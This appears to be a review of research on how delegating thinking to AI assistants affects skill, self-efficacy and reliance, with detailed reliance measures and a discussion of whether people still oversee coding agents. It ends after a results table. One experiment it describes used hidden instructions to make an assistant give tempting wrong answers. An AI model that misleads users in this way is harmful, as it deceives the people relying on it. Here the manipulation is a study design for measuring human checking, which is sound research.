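# Delegating Thinking to AI: Effects on Skill, Self-Efficacy and Reliance, and the Role of Oversight Design

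## Delegation, oversight, skill and self-efficacy: the basic ideas

People have long delegated some of their thinking to tools, such as arithmetic to calculators and route-finding to satellite navigation. They can now also delegate writing, analysis, diagnosis and programming to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text and code from huge collections of both. Work often improves while people are using an assistant, but researchers disagree about how this affects people's own ability and their sense of that ability.

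Suppose a programmer has to use a software library she has never seen. She describes the task to an AI assistant, pastes in the code it returns, checks that it runs, and moves on. Some weeks later the program starts losing records, and she has to find the fault.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment close to the first half of this story. They asked 52 Python programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. Half had an assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude and where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The assistant did not make people reliably faster, either.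 (The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the result cannot settle what either group would have known weeks later.)

Delegation means letting an AI do part or all of the reasoning in a task that the person could have attempted. Someone who asks an AI for today's exchange rate is not delegating, because thinking could not have produced the number. Delegation also comes in degrees. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, imagine a student with a maths problem who could have the AI submit the answer, read through its solution first, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. A programmer using Trio has similar options, and could ask how it handles errors and write the rest herself.

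### Offloading, reliance and trust

Delegating thinking to AI is one form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. Notebooks took over memory and calculators took over arithmetic, but an AI assistant can also summarise, propose ideas and choose between them. Risko told TIME (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

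Offloading is not harmful in itself. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that it can free attention for something else and even improve memory for new material. In their account, the harm depends on whether people hand over the work that the task is meant to train them to do. They call a learner's request for the complete solution "answer offloading" and contrast it with asking for just enough help to continue.

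Reliance is the observable extent to which a person's decision follows the AI's output. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. The programmer may think the assistant sloppy but paste its code anyway because she wants to finish work, relying on it completely despite trusting it little. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as one of several influences on reliance. They also note that reliance is usually a matter of degree, although it is simpler to discuss as all or nothing.

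Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In the older literature on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. This differs slightly from over-reliance because the adopted answer may be correct.

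If the assistant's code had been flawless, the programmer's reliance on it would have been perfectly appropriate, but she would still have learned little about Trio. Maier and colleagues argue more generally that most research on reliance examines what people should do with advice that may be wrong, whereas in learning even correct help can replace the thinking that the learner needed to do.

### Skill, and belief in one's skill

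Deskilling is a fall in the unaided performance of someone who already had the skill. The programmer in the example never knew Trio, so she failed to acquire that skill rather than losing it. A colleague who had written Trio programs for years, then let an assistant write them all and could no longer debug one, would be deskilled.

Writers often don't distinguish between losing a skill and failing to learn it. Maier and colleagues use "deskilling" both for high-school students who learn less mathematics and for experienced doctors who get worse at spotting growths in the bowel. Showing that someone has lost skill requires some record of how good they were before, while a failure to learn shows up only in comparison with people who learned another way. The remedies also differ, since an expert may need refresher practice and a beginner needs to build the skill through practice. Fan (2026),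 in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies the labels "expert" and "beginner" to a person in a particular domain, so a professional engineer using an unfamiliar library is still forming the skill of using it.

Cash and colleagues also distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which many skills draw on. They expect delegation to erode the skills people hand over, but are much less sure that it affects the underlying abilities, because those seem hard to change. "Brain training" programmes, for example, improve performance on the trained task and little else. The authors are arguing by analogy from attempts to raise ability, and they leave open what decades of delegation, or delegation from early childhood, might do.

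Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a given task themselves. The concept comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, whose 2006 guide to measuring it is the basis of Imperial College London's *What is self-efficacy?*. Bandura recommended asking people what they *can* do, because asking what they *will* do measures intention. He also wanted the questions to be specific to a domain and to cover easier and harder versions of the activity. A suitable question for the programmer would be how sure she is that she can find out, without AI, why a Trio program loses records.

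Confidence in a single answer is separate from self-efficacy. A programmer may feel certain that a function is correct because it passed its tests, yet doubt that she could have written it. She may also be confident in her debugging but have no idea whether the code on her screen is right.

Beliefs of this kind also affect who delegates. *Intention offloading*, a study of why people set reminders, cites earlier findings that people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, regardless of how good their memory actually is. If the same holds for AI, some people will delegate work they could have done well themselves. They would then get less practice, and their skill might decline to match their low confidence. This loop is plausible, but evidence about reminders alone cannot establish it.

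### Active and passive oversight

A person usually remains responsible for what the AI produces. Oversight is active when that person forms their own judgement about the output, for example by answering first, or by editing, questioning or rejecting what the AI offers. It is passive when the person can see and stop the output, but it takes effect without that judgement.

A designer can give users an active role, but they may still behave passively. Fan distinguishes the two with separate symbols for the condition a system sets up and the thinking a person actually does in it. A person can click through an interface built around hints without thinking, or check the work of one that simply delivers answers. In Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings, four participants had the assistant write the code, pasted it in, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others did almost the same, but then asked the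 assistant questions until they understood the code, and averaged 86%. The groups were small and participants chose how to work, so these figures illustrate the distinction but can't show that the questions caused the higher scores.

Programming agents, which run commands as well as write code, show the gap between role and conduct at a larger scale. Many ask permission before each command, so the user formally reviews everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this turns the user into an "approver" who stops paying close attention after enough prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's own agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

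Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic ran a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 13.6% stopped it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and people protecting their own files might do better than the testers, who were not. Still, most of the testers don't seem to have really reviewed the command.

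A person who stops approving each step can still oversee an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on Anthropic's usage data, says that experienced users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in.

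### The ironies of automation

The worry that an overseer may lose the ability to oversee long predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

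Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and in few moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may therefore handle the controls like a beginner. The job also calls for more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong when an operator has to step in.

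The same goes for knowledge. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to devise a strategy, which requires understanding how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people can recall such understanding efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop it only by using it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have them. Her paper therefore describes both experts who lose a skill and successors who never acquire it. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but an operator summoned by an alarm does not have that time.

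Watching is no easier. Bainbridge drew on studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for the operator to then judge whether those decisions are right.

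As remedies, she proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, giving them time on a simulator. The final irony was that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human.

The programmer's position is easier in some respects. Her program usually doesn't change while she reads it, unlike a running chemical plant, and she can ask the assistant to find the bug, which it often does. But she is then left with the faults the assistant could not find, a position similar to that of Bainbridge's operator. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument directly to AI agents, and add that people who learn a job with an agent at hand may never develop the expertise needed to step in. Their position paper relies on studies of many different kinds of automation, so whether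 a given group of users loses the ability to step in still has to be measured case by case.

### How delegation could cost skill, or build it

Delegation leads to skill loss most directly by reducing how often people recall what they know. Recalling how Trio passes data between tasks makes it easier for the programmer to recall again, and she misses that practice whenever the assistant supplies the line. Cash and colleagues describe using a skill as necessary to avoid forgetting it. This mechanism applies to both experts and beginners.

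Delegating to AI may also reduce learning by leaving people fewer mistakes to work through. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The researchers think this is why this group scored higher, particularly on debugging. The scores fit this explanation, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors independently of access to AI.

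Delegation might also weaken persistence, because a person who can get an answer in seconds gets little practice at staying with a hard problem. This may matter for learning, since conditions that make practice feel harder often produce more lasting learning, a pattern psychologists call "desirable difficulties". Fan concludes that an assistant that removes the difficulty by default would also remove some of the learning.

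Not every difficulty is desirable, though. In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers without AI lost so much time to ordinary Python syntax that only 60% finished both tasks. Those struggles had nothing to do with Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main study to remove them. An assistant that handled the syntax and left Trio to the programmer would have served the same purpose. The best case for delegation as an aid to learning is that it can free time and attention for the harder part of a task, provided the person still does that part.

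An assistant can also supply material to learn from. Its output can serve as a worked example, a solution with its steps laid out, which a beginner can study and imitate. It can also comment on the learner's own attempt, quickly and as often as the learner likes. Cash and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that both uses can improve later performance, even after the AI is gone. Beginners may need fairly explicit help of this kind. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which feedback that told students what to change led to far more revision than prompts that only asked them to reflect, and a mixture of both did best. (Revising a piece of work is of course no guarantee of having learned from it.)

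All of these mechanisms can operate at the same time. The programmer may learn a good pattern from the assistant's code but, because the code worked the first time, learn nothing about how it can fail.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

Performance with AI, performance without it, and belief in one's own ability can each change in a different direction. The first two correspond to a long-standing distinction in research on learning, between how well people do during practice and what they can still do later and under other conditions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of users of a competitive programming site, illustrates this with two programmers, one who substitutes AI for practice and one who uses it to complement practice. They can submit the same AI-assisted work but differ in the skill they have acquired.

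People's belief in their own ability can follow their performance with AI, their performance without it, or neither. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and they did score lower on the quiz. In a high-school mathematics experiment that Maier and colleagues cite, students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse once it was removed and did not recognise the decline. A run of successful projects with an assistant might also raise the programmer's confidence in her debugging even though she does no debugging herself. Her employer could not detect this from the finished code, and asking her how capable she feels might not help much.

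## How reliance and skill are measured

AI-written code can look exactly like the user's own, so to measure reliance, researchers need to know what the user would have answered alone. They usually ask her for an answer, show her the AI's advice, and then let her keep or change her answer. Psychologists first used this design, called the judge–advisor system, to study advice between people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately and found that 20 used this design.

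The first answer matters because a person whose final answer is close to the AI's may have moved a long way towards the AI or agreed with it all along, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

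*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* illustrates the weight of advice with the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam. Someone first guesses 400 km, receives the advice 500 km, and settles on 450 km. She has moved 50 of the 100 km towards the advice, so its weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 400 km and 1 if she had adopted 500 km.

People usually give advice less than half the weight in their final estimates. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested expertise. The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either, so people who move only a third of the way often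 lose some accuracy. But they are right to hold back if the advice is worse than their own guess, and the weight of advice doesn't take into account how good the advice was.

The average weight a person gives to advice may also not reflect how they treat it on any one occasion. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. An earlier study by Soll and Larrick found that individual weights peaked at 0, 0.5 and 1. Love and colleagues therefore had 89 people make many similar estimates of the mix of colours in a display, so that they could analyse each person separately, and found that most people averaged their own estimates with the advice.

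The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded the 2.33% of answers where this happened. The weight can also be misleadingly large when the advice is very close to the first answer. If the first answer is 400, the advice 401 and the final answer 405, the weight is 5, although the person has barely changed their answer. This must happen more often when the person and the AI are both good at the task, since their answers are then close together.

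Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are possible in ordinary cases too, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. With a first guess of 400 and advice of 500, a final answer of 520 gives 1.2, and one of 380 gives −0.2. Researchers disagree about what to do with such values:

- *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows the common practice of setting anything above 1 to 1, and puts such cases at about 6% of those in the literature.
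- *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* drops them. There, 97% of 792 final answers fell between the first answer and the advice.
- *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) caps the weight at 5, because a person who combines the advice with her own knowledge may end up more confident than the adviser.

So the person who moved from 400 to 405 on advice of 401 would count as a full adopter in the first study, be excluded from the second, and score 5 in the third. Some researchers also use absolute values in the formula. A person who moves from 400 to 350 after advice of 500 then scores 0.5, the same as one who moves to 450, even though she moved away from the advice.

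### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions have no middle option, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, or whether to make a loan. For these decisions, researchers often measure the agreement rate, which is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch rate, which is the share of decisions in which the person changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so neither can show whether the person's reliance was appropriate.

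*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that how often a person follows an AI's advice does not determine how accurate their decisions are. In its example, an AI gets seven of ten decisions right, and a person follows it in seven of the ten. If she follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are right. If she follows all three wrong recommendations and overrides three correct ones, only four are right. Accuracy of 60% or 80% is also possible. Someone who follows 70% of the advice at random can expect 58% accuracy, which is worse than the 70% she would get by letting the AI decide.

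Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures based on whether a person's first answer and the AI's advice are correct. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Both range from 0 to 100%, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

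Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge the same 100 hotel reviews. Each gets 70 right at first, and so does the AI. Each disagrees with the AI on 40 reviews, and the AI is right on half of those. They all keep their answers when the AI agrees with them. When it disagrees, Ana switches mostly when the AI is right, Ben switches at random, and Carla always switches.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
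| First answer right, advice right (50 reviews): switches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First answer wrong, advice right (20 reviews): switches | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| First answer right, advice wrong (20 reviews): switches | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| First answer wrong, advice wrong (10 reviews): switches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Switch rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 50% | 100% |
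| Relative self-reliance | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Final answer matches the AI when the AI is wrong | 40% | 67% | 100% |
| Final answers right | 86% | 70% | 70% |

Ana and Ben have the same agreement rate and the same switch rate, but Ana gains 16 correct answers from the advice and Ben gains none. (The weight of advice would not separate them either. With "genuine" as 1 and "fake" as 0, it can only be 0 or 1 when they disagree with the AI, and for both of them it averages 0.5.)

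The second-last row gives a simpler, common measure of over-reliance, which requires only the person's final answer and the AI's. By that measure, Ana over-relies in 12 of the 30 cases in which the AI is wrong. In ten of those 12, however, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice, so the AI misled her only twice. This is the main reason Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. But if Ana's job is to catch the AI's errors, their measure omits ten that she missed. Schemmer and colleagues accept that such cases matter for the joint performance of person and AI, but they do not count them as reliance.

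In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people each judged 16 hotel reviews. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its classification, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly changed. They describe the 29.6% as severe under-reliance. That seems too harsh, because participants who couldn't tell good advice from bad had nothing to gain by switching more. The reviews had been picked so that the AI was right on only half of them, and people alone scored about 55%.

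Two measures are useful when they move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people easier to persuade, whether or not the AI was right. These explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

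A single combined score can hide whether people can tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell the difference. If most of the advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the combined score.

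### Relying too much, or on the wrong occasions

Ben and Carla both end with 70 correct answers, but they would need different help. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate the two problems. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up the ability to know how often the AI is right in general with the ability to judge whether it is right this time. The definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she seems to rely on it too little, but researchers who look at the individual errors often find that most come from following bad advice.

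Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It is 50% for Ana and Ben and 100% for Carla. Guo and colleagues then compare each person's score with three other scores.

The baseline is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. For the 100 reviews, each policy gets 70 right. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the review and both answers, and makes the best choice between the answers that this information allows. If the information were always enough to identify a correct answer when there was one, she would get 90 right, because both answers are wrong in the other ten cases. The last comparison is with an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but chooses the best cases in which to do so.

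Write B for the person's actual score, R₀ for the baseline, R for the benchmark and Rₘ for the score of the constrained ideal decision-maker. The losses are then:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Ben follows the AI in half of the disagreements, which is exactly the right amount. An ideal decision-maker could follow it that often and still score 90. His reliance loss is therefore 0, and his discrimination loss is (90 − 70)/20 = 1, the whole of the possible gain. Ana's losses are 0 and 0.2. For Carla it is the other way round from Ben. Anyone who always follows the AI scores 70, however perceptive she is, so Carla's reliance loss is 1 and her discrimination loss 0. (The zero does not mean that Carla is good at spotting bad advice. She never tries, so the data cannot show whether she could.)

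Losses are measured in points scored because a deviation from the ideal reliance level may lower the score a lot or not at all. For instance, if the person and the AI are both guessing, it makes no difference how often she follows the AI.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reinterpret a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so reducing people's general trust in it would have addressed the smaller problem.

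They also reanalysed a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' answers. In such a setting, failing to beat the AI is weak evidence about a person's judgement. Compared with highlighting the important words, telling people the AI's overall accuracy reduced discrimination loss but left reliance loss about the same, although it might be expected mainly to correct how often people follow the AI.

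The approach's weak point is its benchmark. Every hotel review is different, so an ideal decision-maker calculated directly from the data appears to know the answer to each one, as in the example of the 100 reviews. Guo and colleagues treat that as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker learn only what holds for each group. Their conclusions held with both bounds, but the exact size of the discrimination loss depends on how much anyone could have known.

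### When there is no first answer

Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's advice changes the behavior being studied, because committing to an answer is itself a form of active oversight and participants may cling to it. Schoeffer and colleagues raise this concern and add that in many real decisions, nobody judges the case independently before the AI does. Results from the standard design may therefore overstate how independent people are at work.

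If researchers don't ask for a first answer, they can still compare how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, as Shaw and Nave do with their follow rates. But these rates also count cases in which the person already agreed with the AI. Ben chooses at random whenever he and the AI disagree, yet his final answer matches the AI's in 60 of the 70 cases in which it is right (86%) and in 20 of the 30 in which it is wrong (67%). This gap comes entirely from what he knew beforehand, but it makes him seem to have some sense of when to trust the AI.

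With chatbots and agents, there may be no single piece of advice to accept or reject. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) simplified the decision by letting 240 people either accept an AI's output or act on their own. They acknowledge that writing or planning with an AI involves a series of small decisions instead. Programs that suggest the next line of code do offer a similar choice, but it fits less well when a programmer has asked for three versions, merged two of them and rewritten the error handling.

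One way to measure reliance is to compare the person's text with the AI's. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and measured how similar their plans were to an AI's plan. This allows for partial reliance, which suits the task. However, two sensible plans for a camping trip will resemble each other anyway, and a person who rewords all of the AI's ideas will seem more independent than she was.

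Logs of edits and approvals are easy to collect and come from real work, but they are ambiguous. A programmer may leave code unedited because she never read it, or because she read it closely and found nothing wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well such logs reveal careful checking in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality.

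Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not distinguish these cases from the 43 misses, and eye movements, heart measurements and breathing measurements were not reliable guides either. However, people typed nothing for 62% of the time when they resolved the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. This would make sense if the checking consisted largely of reading and thinking, and it means an activity log may miss the most useful part of oversight.

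Time on task was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when people resolved the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the difference may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it, and a long session can also mean that someone was confused or had taken a break.

Planting errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, is the most direct test of whether people check an AI's work, because the researcher knows what the errors are and can see whether people catch them. Anthropic similarly put a dangerous command among the permission prompts. Colombatto and colleagues removed an important step from each of the AI's event plans. People who used the AI wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step. A researcher who looked only at the length of their plans would have missed this.

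The result of such a test depends heavily on which errors it includes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who dealt with the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an overall rate reflects the defects as much as the people. The result also depends on what participants expect. The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had fared. They may have become more careful or just more practised, but someone who has learned that the agent makes hidden mistakes is no longer in the position of an ordinary user. Such tests also need some correct outputs, as this one had, because otherwise a person could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

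Researchers can also ask people how much they rely on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the answers correlated only moderately with how often people followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Questionnaires also differ in what they ask about. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) distinguish belief in one's ability, confidence in a particular answer and trust in the system, none of which is reliance.

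In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had checked properly. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing the same person across tasks. Participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer than usual, but those who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. Finding a defect may also have led participants to think they had been thorough.

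### Testing skill without the AI

None of these measures shows whether a person is gaining or losing skill. The first answers in the standard design come close, because people give them without help. If Ana judged 100 new reviews every month, a fall in her first answers from 70 correct to 60 would suggest that she was losing skill. But she knows that advice is coming, so she may not try very hard, and she may also learn from the advice. A cleaner test is to take the AI away completely and measure how well she does.

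A test given right after the task, like Shen and Tamkin's quiz on the Trio library, measures what people can do while the work is still fresh, whereas a delayed test measures what they retain, which is usually what teachers and employers care about. Delaying the test can reverse the ranking of two ways of practising if one of them involves desirable difficulties. With a delayed test, researchers also have to know what people did between the task and the test. If half of the group kept using Trio at work, the results will also reflect that extra practice.

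People who have used an AI for a long time may do badly on a test on their first day without it, either because they have lost the skill or because they have lost their usual way of working and need an hour to adjust. A second test shortly afterwards would help separate these two causes. If performance recovers within an afternoon, most of the skill was probably still there.

A transfer test uses problems that differ from the practised ones. A programmer who has memorised a pattern from the assistant's code can reproduce it in a similar task, so a more demanding test would use a fault she has never seen or another library built on the same ideas. How different the problems should be depends on the test's purpose. Someone who must step in when an agent fails needs to handle unfamiliar faults, and a quiz on function names would be a poor measure of that ability.

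The test also has to measure ability, not willingness to try. People who are used to an assistant may give up sooner on an artificial exercise, especially if nothing depends on it. Giving up sooner could be an important effect of delegation, but it differs from forgetting how to do the work. Paying for correct answers and recording how long people try can help distinguish the two.

A test score earned without AI means little without a comparison. Suppose that experienced Trio programmers average 80 points before they start using an assistant and 74 after three months with it. The drop could reflect deskilling, a harder second test, or fatigue from repeated testing. A control group that kept working by hand and took the same tests would help distinguish deskilling from the other explanations. If the control group's average also fell from 80 to 74, the assistant probably didn't cause the drop,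 but if it stayed at 80, the evidence for deskilling would be much stronger.

A control group can also reveal a loss that a baseline alone would not show. If beginners improve from 20 points to 50 with an AI, while others improve from 20 to 67 without one, the AI users' before-and-after scores show that they learned, but only a comparison with the other group shows that they could have learned more.

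The baseline also helps account for differences between groups that existed from the start. If programmers choose whether to use an assistant, those who choose it may be weaker, busier or less interested in Trio, and a lower score afterwards could reflect any of these. Random assignment makes such differences unlikely in a large group, though they can still arise by chance in a small one. Shen and Tamkin did not need a baseline test because Trio was new to everyone, but a study of deskilling does need one.

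Researchers also have to decide whether to give both groups the same tasks or the same amount of time. If the tasks are the same, the AI users may finish early and so get less practice. If the time is the same, they may complete more tasks and see more examples. Both comparisons are fair, but the first measures learning per task and the second measures learning per hour, so an assistant could look harmful in one and harmless in the other. Excluding participants who don't finish can also distort the results. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot, many of the programmers without AI ran out of time, and a study that tested only those who finished would have left out the slowest of that group.

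Outside the laboratory, it is often too late for a baseline test or a control group. Employers seldom test their staff before introducing AI, and once everyone in a department uses the same assistant, nobody is left to compare them with.

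## Experiments on whether people check an AI's answers

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Because one addition is enough to find the mistake, researchers can use these puzzles to test whether people check an AI's answer when checking is easy.

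Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven reworded puzzles of this kind across three experiments. Most participants could chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore the assistant, and they typed in their own final answers.

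In Study 1, 121 people worked without the assistant and 238 had access to it. People without it got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access got 71.0% right on puzzles where the assistant was right and 31.5% where it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. They opened it on 54.4% of the puzzles where the assistant was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they opened it, they gave the assistant's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

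People adopted wrong advice on about 42% of the puzzles where it was offered (the product of the last two rates, 0.528 × 0.798). But accuracy on those puzzles was only 14 points lower than in the group without AI. So in about 28 of every 42 cases where people adopted wrong advice, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer. This estimate is rough because the people who opened the chat may have been worse at the puzzles than those who didn't.

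The same figures show how accurate an assistant has to be before access to it pays. If it is right on a share p of the puzzles and people behave as they did in Study 1, access leaves their average score unchanged when

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

which gives p = 14.3/39.5, or about 36%. Above that, people do better on average with the assistant than without it. In the experiment it was right about half the time, so people with access averaged about 51%, some five points more than the others. (The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, and people would probably stop consulting an assistant that they knew to be wrong most of the time.)

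Confidence rose by more than accuracy. At the end of the test, people with the assistant rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Both groups were overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 26 points with the assistant and 20 without. People who had received more wrong advice were not reliably less confident. (This is confidence in their answers, not self-efficacy.)

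### Time pressure, money and feedback

Shaw and Nave expected people to rely more on the assistant when they were short of time and less when they had a reason to be careful, and tested this in Studies 2 and 3. Everyone in these studies could use the assistant on every puzzle except one, which was randomly placed and served as the comparison. The table shows how often people followed the assistant, counting only puzzles on which they opened the chat.

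| | Right answers without AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

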